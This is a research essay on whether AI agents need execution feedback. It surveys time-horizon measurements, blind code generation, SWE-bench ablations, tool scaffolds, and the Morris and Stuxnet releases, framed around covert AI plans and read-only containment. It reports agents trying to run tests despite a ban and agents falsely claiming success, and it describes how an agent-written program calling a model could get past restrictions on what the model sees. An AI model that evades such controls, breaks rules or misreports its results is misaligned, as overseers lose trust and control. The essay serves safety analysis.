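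METR's original paper on long tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports similar findings. METR's researchers read transcripts of agents at work and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which had often repeated actions that didn't work. The agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops and on tasks where they had to seek out relevant information.

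### A half-life for agents

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with length, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

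S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T50 is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T50 × log2(1/0.8), or 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For a 99% success rate, the multiplier is 0.0145. An agent with a half-life of one hour would therefore be 80% reliable on 19-minute tasks and 99% reliable only on 52-second tasks.

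Ord found that these curves fit METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curves, which have one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. People may recover better from mistakes, but combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

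The formula fits newer models less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on", which means that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

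*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't support either conclusion about what happens inside a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 44 minutes and its 80% horizon is 7 minutes, about a sixth as long. The hazard seems to decline because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so its successes on longer tasks are nearly all on easy ones.

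Tasks do seem to differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao avoids the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding at a task twice is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Two successes are easier than that if the hazard rises within a task, and harder if it falls. The method never showed a falling hazard in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's first data set, it gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the second data set, it gave the same evidence for three of the five strongest models that Zhao could test in the same way, but this evidence disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when he kept only tasks whose length METR had measured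 by timing people.

Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound within a task, as they do for the driving program that never recovers, or long tasks might be harder for agents, minute for minute, than short ones. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths to tell these apart. Until someone does, it will remain unknown whether the errors of today's agents compound over a long task, even when the agents can see the results of their actions.

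The disagreement matters most for plans that need to be very reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Calculating it from the Opus 4.5 figures gives about four minutes with Ord's formula and about seven seconds with METR's type of curve. A covert plan may need reliability this high if a single failure would get it noticed, and the published horizons are very little help in estimating how long a task an agent can complete at that level.

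### METR's horizons in late 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt each task, and for most tasks uses the average time of those who succeed. It gives the model a scaffold with tools, starts six runs per task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a program can check. A five-hour horizon refers to human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

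In 2025, Ord reported that horizons were doubling every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for some of the long ones it had only estimates of how long people would take. It later warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

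METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

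The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

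An extra minute of human time also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This fits poorly with Ord's half-life model, which assumes the same chance of failure in every minute.

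Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Agents may do worse on such tasks because they get less feedback while they work, since no quick test shows whether an evaluation is good. But the lack of a quick test also makes it harder for developers to train models on these tasks, and METR's results don't separate the two causes.

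### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on tasks that are closer to a hostile plan. It built two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, and counts how many steps of an attack an agent completes on its own. The attack on a corporate network has 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system has 7. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, limiting each to a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

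With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The best single run reached step 22. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and the 7-step attack in 3 of 10.

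The attack on the industrial system had fewer steps than the one on the corporate network, but it was harder. If every step had the same chance of working, the Mythos results would imply a success rate of 84% per step on the industrial system and 98.4% on the corporate network. The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless the steps are of similar size, and this also applies to the 50-step letter.

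The effect of the token budget is harder to interpret. A larger budget lets an agent issue more commands, read more replies and retry after failures. It also lets the agent think for longer before each action, which would help even without feedback. AISI's figures combine the two effects, so they don't show how much of the 59% came from additional feedback.

### Two agents with the same score

METR's tasks and AISI's ranges both let agents see the results of their commands, so the scores include the effect of any errors the agents fixed along the way. The scores show what agents can do with plentiful feedback, but provide little evidence of how much feedback the agents needed.

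Two agents could both complete a 50-step task 88% of the time with different error rates. One makes a mistake on one step in 400 and never corrects its mistakes. The other makes a mistake on one step in 20 and retries each failed step once. Without feedback, the first would still succeed 88% of the time, but the second would succeed only 7.7% of the time. Today's agents presumably lie somewhere in between. METR notes that they take fewer actions than people do and often write code in one go, which suggests that they rely on feedback less than human programmers do.

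Counting an agent's retries in its transcripts would help, but it wouldn't fully answer the question. An agent that can easily test its work has little reason to get everything right the first time, and it might plan more carefully if it knew it would never see the results. Researchers therefore have to remove the feedback, which they have done most often by asking models to write code without running it.

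## What can a model achieve with code it never sees run?

Suppose the shop's owner asks the technician for a script, a short program to back up his orders every night. She could write it from his description alone, post it and hear nothing more. Or she could ask for copies of the server's files and read them before writing. Either way, she could trace an imaginary order through the script on paper, line by line, before posting it.

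All of this is blind code generation, because she never runs the script. Writing from a description alone is level 1 on the scale of access, and reading the files first is level 2. Working through the script on paper gives her no feedback, because whatever she finds follows from what she already knew. Doing so can still improve the script, because people and models don't notice everything that follows from what they know.

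### Programs written from a description

Programming contests are a good test of writing code from a description, because the problem statement contains every fact the program needs. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) tested several models on 165 contest problems. OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 42% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast solved 79% when they wrote each program in one go. Lee and Huang also built a scaffold that has the model plan, write tests, run its program and correct it, which raised GPT-4o's score to 77%. The stronger model therefore did slightly better without running its code than the weaker one did with testing, although the models may have seen some of the problems in training.

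*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026) tests whether a method that never runs the code can match one that does, using 80 problems that appeared after the models' training data ended. In the paper's method, DryRUN, the model writes a plan, revises it twice and turns it into a program. It then invents an input, traces what the program would do with it without running it, and corrects the plan and program. It does this twice, then reads through the program a final time. The comparison method, CodeSIM, runs the program on the examples in the problem statement and has the model look for the fault if it fails.

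| Method | Runs the code? | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one go | No | 46.3% | 62.9% |
| DryRUN | No | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| CodeSIM | Yes | 64.2% | 74.6% |

Every method that runs the code, or has the model imagine running it, did better than writing the code in a single attempt. DryRUN did better than CodeSIM with one model and worse with the other, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

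### Imagined runs

Most of DryRUN's gain came from planning. On the 37 hardest problems, GPT-5 mini solved 28% in one go, 43% with a plan and 49% after revising the plan twice. Two rounds of imagined execution raised this by less than one percentage point, or one more correct program in 111 attempts. The final read-through added almost four points. Silva and Perera also tried a small model with 7 billion parameters, which solved 6 of the 18 easy problems with DryRUN and 13 with CodeSIM. It couldn't follow the long instructions and often made coding errors, so it had more to gain from running its programs.

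Imagined runs are unreliable because models tend to conclude that their code works. In one of Lee and Huang's examples, a model traces a faulty function for rotating a list and decides that the output matches the expected one, but an actual run gives a different list. When they replaced the sandbox runs of GPT-4o's own tests with imagined ones, its success rate fell from 77.0% to 69.1%. It fell about three times as far, to 53.3%, when they instead stopped asking the model to think of awkward inputs before it planned.

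Input size also matters. Silva and Perera saw models give up on tracing large numbers. In one case, an error message had already shown that the program failed, so the model labelled the code wrong without finding the fault. When models chose their own inputs, they picked ones small enough to trace. An imagined run can therefore catch mistakes that show up in small cases, but it can't supply facts about the world that the model lacks.

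### Repairing a project without running it

Most programming happens inside an existing project, where a programmer can learn a lot by reading. SWE-bench, a widely used test of this work, consists of problems that people reported in public Python projects and developers later fixed. An agent receives the report and the project as it was before the fix, and its repair succeeds if the project passes tests chosen for that problem.

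In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started by examining how much agents normally run code. In 7,745 published records of agents working on SWE-bench, they ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. The averages ranged from 2 for GPT-5.2 in one scaffold to almost 19 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

They then measured how much running code helped. They gave 200 tasks, 100 each from two selections called Lite and Verified, to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each task under five different rules, for 3,000 attempts in total. Under the loosest rule, the agent could run anything. Under the strictest, its instructions forbade it to run tests or project scripts, and the other software the project depends on was missing, but it could still search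 and read every file.

| Agent | Tasks | Solved without execution | Solved with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% |

On average, the two commercial agents' success rate was 1.25 percentage points higher when they could run code. Of their 400 pairs of attempts, 363 had the same result with and without execution, 21 succeeded only with it and 16 only without it. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it couldn't run code.

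Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and roughly half of these attempts revealed whether a test passed. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code solved 63% of them, so the leaked test outcomes explain little of the original result.

Under the remaining rules, agents were either limited to one or three test runs or only reminded that running code uses resources. Success did not rise steadily with the number of runs allowed. Codex solved 74% of the Lite tasks with no runs and 68% with a limit of one. OpenCode did best with a limit of one, solving 14% of Lite and 17% of Verified. With unlimited runs, test output took up much of its model's context window, and it more often finished without producing a repair.

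### Why running the code helped so little

The commercial agents could find the fault by reading the code. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited the right file more than 95% of the time in either case. They made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts, depending on the agent and the rule, so in those attempts no later test result led them to change the repair.

The tests also told the agents little about whether a repair was right, so the agents had plenty of progress feedback but very little outcome feedback. On the tasks the agents failed, 81% of Claude Code's repairs and all of Codex's had passed at least one of the agent's own checks. Suppose 65% of an agent's repairs are right and a right repair always passes such a check. Before the check, there are 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether a repair is right. The check removes only 0.11 of those bits if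 81% of wrong repairs also pass, and none if all of them pass.

The small gap is therefore partly evidence that the agents could work without feedback, and partly evidence that the feedback they arranged for themselves was poor. If an agent wrote better checks, its performance might drop more when it couldn't run them.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the test files that five models wrote for the 500 Verified tasks. The files contained about five statements that print a value for every statement that checks one. The agents seem to have used these files more to see what a program does than to decide whether it is right.

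The researchers then changed the prompts. When asked to write new tests, GPT-5.2 did so on nearly every task and solved 359 of 500, as many as before. It gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer tasks when given the same request. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks, respectively, when asked not to write tests. None of these changes is statistically significant, though a true loss of about six percentage points is still possible for Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment removed only one use of execution.

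Models of similar ability differ greatly in how much they test their code. Left to itself, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 72%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them on 84% and solved 74%. GPT-5.2 also ran the fewest tests in Lin and colleagues' records, and its performance in Codex barely fell when they prevented it from running code. A developer who wants to know how much a read-only setting would reduce performance, or how much protection it would give, therefore has to test each model separately.

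### A larger loss on the same kind of task

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that execution matters much more. They tested four open models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python. They averaged the results of three attempts at each task.

| Model | Verified, without / with execution | Multilingual, without / with execution |
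|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% / 80.2% | 57.2% / 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% / 71.3% | 50.7% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% / 69.6% | 44.3% / 54.7% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 57.7% / 62.2% | 42.2% / 44.1% |

The models lost between 4.5 and 14.4 points on the Verified tasks. Only MiniMax-M2.5 clearly lost more on the multilingual tasks, although one might expect models to need more feedback in languages they know less well.

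Chance could account for part of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues. With only 100 tasks, the 95% range for Claude Code's gap on Verified runs from about 5 points in favour of working without execution to about 11 points against it. Codex's result is harder to explain by chance, because only 4 of its 100 Verified tasks came out differently. The rules also differed, as Ludwig and colleagues' execution-free setup ruled out Python altogether, while Lin and colleagues left a basic interpreter that could run simple commands. The larger study is better evidence that execution usually helps, and Codex's result is evidence that a strong model can sometimes do nearly as well without it.

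Models keep much of their ability even where the losses are larger. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, still solved more than two-thirds of the Verified tasks without running any code. An agent that can't run code is therefore worse at ordinary repairs but can still make many of them, and the same presumably holds for harmful changes of similar difficulty in code it can read.

### Practice at working blind

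SWE-Hero-32B lost the least on both sets of tasks. Ludwig and colleagues had trained it first on 300,000 records of an agent repairing projects without running them, then on 13,000 records of an agent that could run them. Its small loss suggests that a model's need for feedback depends on its training as well as on the task, since training in which an agent can always run its code puts little pressure on it to learn to work without doing so.

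Feedback can also enter the training data. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code Pairs*, trained models to translate Fortran programs into C++, using records of two models discussing, testing and correcting translations. When they removed the execution results from these records, the trained CodeLlama-13B's test success rate fell from 74.10% (483 of 652 translations) to 73.93% (482 of 652).

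The comparison changed only what the model learned from. The model didn't see its translations run during the test in either case, so the result doesn't show that models don't need execution feedback. Another trained model's success rate rose from 75.3% to 82.2% when the researchers gave it up to three rounds of error messages from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

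### Where running makes most of the difference

Engineers use Simulink to build models of machines and control systems from connected blocks and simulate how they behave over time. *SimuVerity* (2026) selected ten tasks, each from a different field of engineering, on which Claude Opus 4.8 had done well. With all its tools, the agent scored 78.5 overall. When it could still build, inspect and compile a model but not simulate it, its score fell to 7.9, and only a third of its attempts produced a model that ran.

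The researchers chose tasks on which the agent had done well, so its performance would probably have fallen somewhat even if simulation made no difference, but not by this much. The size of the drop is still hard to interpret because nearly half the attempts without simulation delivered no model at all. Some of the drop may come from agents that never finished rather than agents that finished with a wrong model.

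Results in robotics are more moderate. In *From Digital to Physical* (2026), coding agents trained simulated robots, and their mean success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.50 when they lost the text output of their runs but kept video and measurements of the training. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs for flying robots. Their success rate was 48% with a record of each run and 75% when they also had tools to investigate why an attempt had failed.

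In these tasks, the code's behavior depends on something outside the code. A programmer can often see from a line of Python that it handles an empty list wrongly. Seeing from a diagram whether a motor will settle at the right speed is much harder, because that depends on many parts interacting over time. Ordinary software has such faults too. Ludwig and colleagues mention race conditions, errors that appear only when two processes run in a certain order, as a case where reading the code is likely to fail.

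### From one bug to a long plan

The agents in the SWE-bench results started with much of the information they needed. The project's files contain most of the local facts that a repair needs, and they don't change while the agent is reading. The problem report often describes a failure that somebody saw when running the program, so the agent has the result of a run it didn't have to make.

The agents may also be reproducing some fixes from their training data. Lin and colleagues argue against this because the repairs from the two conditions usually differed and OpenCode's model finished training before the Verified selection appeared. But developers had already fixed the selected problems in public, so the fixes could still have been in the training data. An agent planning against a private system would have no published answer to reproduce.

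The repairs were short as well. Of the 100 Verified tasks that Lin and colleagues used, 62 needed a change in only one place. A long plan would involve many pieces of work, so small reductions in the success rate for each would compound. If a plan required ten independent pieces of work, each as hard as a Verified task, MiniMax-M2.5's rates would imply an 11% chance of getting all ten right with execution and 2.6% without it. Many steps in a real plan would be easier than a Verified task, but the relative gap between the two conditions would still widen with every step.

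A live system also involves facts that no file contains, such as how full the disk is, who is logged in and what an administrator changed this morning. None of the experiments here tested whether a model can write a long plan for an unfamiliar live system without seeing any results. Models' performance on Silva and Perera's contest problems and Lin and colleagues' repairs shows that a model can often write a correct piece of code without seeing it run, and such a plan would need many correct pieces.

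### Programs that look on their author's behalf

A program can run as a closed loop, responding to the conditions it encounters, even if its author never sees it run. The technician's backup script, for example, can check whether the disk has room, try again if the connection drops and stop if the orders file is missing.

As in the 50-step repair, a retry helps only if the script detects the failure, and that depends on which failures its author anticipated. She has also never run the failure-handling code, which may itself contain mistakes.

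In the worst case, the model has to prepare a response to everything its program might find, which is the added difficulty in Rintanen's results on planning under partial observability. In practice, the same response works in most situations, so a script with a few checks can handle many of them.

A language model could avoid much of the need to plan ahead by writing a program that calls a language model wherever it runs. The second model would see the situation there and respond to things the first had not foreseen. Restricting what the first model can see would then offer little protection, and the program's permissions would matter more. Programs can also end up running far from where they were written, as a software package did in one of the 2026 incidents, when it ran on outside systems.

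### Two releases that nobody could call back

For decades, people have sent programs into places they couldn't watch. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the early internet. According to the appeal court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention. The worm could check whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to copy itself again anyway one time in seven.

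That rate was far too high. Each new copy contacted more computers, so the excess compounded. Computers slowed down or stopped working, and a common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris soon learned what was happening. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the message arrived too late because the network was so clogged.

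The worm did use feedback about each computer it reached, but it lacked information about all the computers together, which no single copy could easily have obtained. Morris received outcome feedback within hours but could not change the copies already running. A trial on a few connected computers might have shown him the problem while he could still alter the rate. His mistake also ruined the plan's secrecy by bringing computers to a halt.

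Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was prepared much more thoroughly. It was a program for sabotaging the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet's builders could not count on steering it once it was inside. They programmed it to check whether it had reached its target equipment and to do damage only there. They also set a date after which it would stop spreading.

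Stuxnet's builders had gained much of their feedback before the release. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges like those at Natanz, which corresponds to level 3, a trial on a copy. Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action. The sabotage, which ran without feedback, therefore seems to have worked at least partly, though preparing it took the resources of a state.

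Stuxnet's spread was less successful. It reached about 100,000 computers, nearly all of them unrelated to the plant. A security company in Belarus found it while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Stuxnet's checks could identify the right equipment, but they couldn't detect that someone in another country had begun analyzing a copy.

### People who carry the results back

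A model without any tools can still receive feedback if a person passes it on. Suppose the owner asks a chatbot for the backup script, runs it and gets an error message. He pastes the message into the chat, the model corrects the script, and he tries again. The chatbot can't run or read anything on his server, but he and the model together form a closed loop. The compiler messages that raised translation success from 75.3% to 82.2% are the kind of text people paste into chats every day.

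While describing his problem, a user may also volunteer local facts that the model would otherwise have to guess, such as which system he uses, where he keeps his files and that he has no other backup. Over a long conversation, a chatbot classified as level 1 can learn much of what an agent at level 2 would find by reading.

An agent can also get feedback more slowly. If a developer accepts a model's code into a project, an agent that reads the project a month later can see whether the code is still there and what people have changed in it. Even an agent with no memory of writing the code can learn this if the project keeps a history. A developer who counts only an agent's tools will therefore underestimate how much the agent can find out.

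A person relays information slowly, however, and can see all of it. The owner sends the model only what he thinks will help with the backup, and he can stop at any time. If the technician had written the script and hidden her birthday greeting in it, the owner would tell her whether the backup worked but would have no reason to report on the greeting.

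## What do tools and scaffolds add?

A scaffold automates what an owner does by hand when he pastes error messages into a chat. Suppose the shop's nightly backup has stopped, and this time the owner asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model his request and a description of the commands it can use. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the files in the backup folder. The scaffold runs the command on the server and adds the output to the context, which is all the text the model receives. The scaffold then sends the whole context back to the model, which writes its next command based on that output. The loop repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or reaches a limit on turns or tokens.

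Between turns, the model keeps only what is in its context. If the developer has set the scaffold to return only the first 100 lines of any output, and the error message is on line 300, the agent can run the right command without receiving the message.

The repair might take five steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | What it now knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the backup folder | The newest backup is from 3 March | When the backups stopped |
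| 2 | Reads the log for 4 March | The script could not find the orders folder | Which part of the script failed |
| 3 | Lists the shop's folders | No folder has the old name, but one has a similar name | That somebody renamed the folder, and its new name |
| 4 | Puts the new name in the script and runs it | The script finishes without an error | That the corrected script runs |
| 5 | Counts the orders in the backup and in the shop's folder | 1,204 in each | That the backup contains every order |

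Before step 1, the model could have listed likely causes from general knowledge, such as a full disk, an expired password or a moved folder, but it couldn't have known which one applied or what the folder's new name was. Step 4 gives progress feedback and step 5 gives outcome feedback. Step 4 would have looked the same if the agent had pointed the script at an old copy of the folder with only half the orders.

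Only step 4 runs the script or changes anything, while the other four steps read what is already on the server. This helps explain why the commercial agents that Lin and colleagues tested lost so little when they could read a project but not run it.

### What each tool adds

In the backup repair, reading files supplied the local facts and running the script tested the change. But the output of a run may omit important faults, since a graphical program can run without errors and still look wrong on the screen. *Coding with Eyes* (2026) tested agents that write such programs. The agents completed 24.8% of tasks with only text and 27.6% when they could also see the screen while looking for faults. Passing a picture of the fault to the part of the system that repairs the code raised this only to 28.3%. Seeing the screen helped the agents find faults more than it helped fix them.

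Network access can provide outcome feedback that local testing can't, such as whether customers can reach the shop's page.

Memory lets an agent use what it learned in earlier sessions. In *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to solve families of visual puzzles, tested them on examples with known answers, and stored the best ones for later use. On TIR-Bench, a set of 746 questions about images, the model answered 62.9% correctly with its ordinary tools and 76.3% when it took its answers from the stored programs and used those tools only as a fallback. The form of the memory mattered. When the researchers turned the same programs into written instructions for the model, it answered only 69.4% correctly.

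The stored programs also improved the results of models that had not helped write them. GPT-5.4 mini's average score across four benchmarks rose from 34.7% to 63.7% using programs built on feedback that only another model had received. An agent that can use what others have stored may therefore have more to work with than its own record of observations suggests.

An agent can also get current observations from elsewhere by contacting other agents. An agent repairing the server could ask another to open the shop's page from outside the network. The experiments in this section didn't vary network access or live contact between agents, so they provide little evidence of how much either helps.

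### From a single attempt to a loop

The history of SWE-bench gives a rough idea of what the loop added. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. In the original set-up, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote a repair from them without being able to open other files or run anything. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

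*SWE-agent* (2024) let the model look around the project, edit files, run commands and decide when to submit a repair. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) collected records of 19 agents on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. SWE-agent solved 22.6% of the tasks with GPT-4 and 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus.

Only part of this rise is due to the loop. The models were newer than Claude 2, and the Verified tasks are a subset that people had screened to remove unclear or unfair problems. Later gains within SWE-agent came from better models, and SWE-agent solved 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

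By August 2026 the best results were much higher, even with a simpler scaffold. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 of the Verified tasks using mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.2% and GPT-5.5 solved 80.5%. A strong model therefore needs little from a scaffold beyond a way to send commands and read the output.

### Planning every lookup in advance

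Many agent loops follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), in which the model writes its reasoning between actions. The method treats each written thought as a kind of action that changes nothing outside the context, but the model reads it before choosing its next command. In the backup repair, the model might read the log, write that the folder may have moved, and then list the shop's folders.

The benefit of mixing reasoning with actions is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on tasks including AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. The gains came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and small changes to those examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could remove the gains. These findings concern where the model should write its reasoning. They don't suggest that agents can do without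 feedback, because the agents in these tests still received the result of each action.

*ReWOO* (2023), short for reasoning without observation, is a more direct challenge. According to *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024), a planner first writes out all the steps, a worker then uses the tools to collect the evidence, and a solver writes the answer from the plan and the evidence. To find out how old the architect of the town library was when it opened, the planner would list searches for the architect's name, the opening year, and the birth year of the person found by the first search, all before any results came back.

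ReWOO did better than methods that observe after every step on several question-answering tests, and it used far fewer tokens. It saves tokens because an ordinary loop resends the whole context to the model at each turn. If each of ten turns adds 500 tokens of results, the model processes 27,500 tokens of results in total, while a solver that receives them all at the end processes 5,000.

ReWOO also performed fairly well when tools failed. One likely reason is that its plan doesn't change when a search returns an error, so the model can't use up its remaining turns trying to fix that error.

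As in Bonet's Mastermind example, the results can all arrive at the end, because looking something up doesn't change the world and the right next search is often predictable. The planner lacks the architect's name, which is a local fact, but it can leave a blank for the worker to fill in.

The backup repair is different because the result of step 2 determines what step 3 should be, so a fixed plan would have to cover every possible fault. An agent can therefore carry out a long series of lookups with almost no feedback until the end, but it needs feedback sooner when each action depends on the result of the last one.

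### Letting the agent choose where to look

*Fly-by-Code*, the study in which agents program flying robots, compared three kinds of feedback. Most tasks involved moving objects in a simulator, such as putting a tool in a basket. Each agent could revise its program up to ten times. The main experiment used Claude Opus 5, with 60 trials per condition.

| What the agent received after each attempt | Trials that succeeded | Trials that ended in a false claim of success |
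|---|---|---|
| The program's log and a final camera image | 31.7% | 25 of 60 |
| The same, plus a step-by-step record with images | 48.3% | 19 of 60 |
| The log and final image, plus the chance to look and probe | 75.0% | 5 of 60 |

The false claims show that the first two groups lacked reliable evidence of where objects ended up. The camera is on the robot, so it often points away from the object when the program ends. An open gripper shows that the robot let go of the hammer, but not that the hammer landed in the basket. Agents with only a log and a final image often assumed that it had. When the task was to push boxes into line, they falsely claimed success in all ten trials.

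In the best condition, the agent could write a second program after each attempt to investigate what had happened. It might fly back and look into the basket, or push a box at several points to see how it turned. This gave it outcome feedback that the original program had not collected.

The comparison favors this condition somewhat. These agents used the simulator better, but they also spent more time in it, because their investigations did not count towards the limit on attempts. The simulator also reset after each attempt, so a failed test did no harm. On a live server, a test can leave something broken or changed.

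### Feedback or just another try?

An agent that improves after receiving feedback may have improved only because it had another chance. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying. They rebuilt 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents and tested 19 combinations of model and scaffold. After a first attempt, each agent revised its work under two conditions, starting from the same files both times. In one it received a diagnosis of the weaknesses in its work, and in the other it received only the original request again.

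Scores rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points with the diagnosis and 4.3 points without it, so about two-fifths of the apparent benefit of feedback came from having a second try. The diagnosis still helped in all 19 combinations, by between 3.0 and 13.5 points. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had built the inner workings of a web application but left only a placeholder where the pages should be. Given a diagnosis of this gap, the model added the pages and forms.

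The agents could run their own code in both conditions, so the 5.8-point difference measures what an outside diagnosis adds to feedback agents can get themselves. This may overstate the benefit, because the diagnosis and the final score were based on the same list of criteria, so agents that received the diagnosis in effect learned how they would be graded. Even so, their revised work scored lower than the original on 9 to 34 of the 129 tasks, depending on the model and scaffold.

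Feedback made less difference in VisualCoding. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of having a model write the puzzle-solving programs. In one, the model saw how its earlier programs had done on each example, including errors and intermediate measurements. In the other, it wrote the same number of programs independently. The system built with feedback answered 75.9% of the TIR-Bench questions correctly, compared with 73.5% for the system built without it. On a second benchmark, MIRA, the scores were 46.6% and 46.0%.

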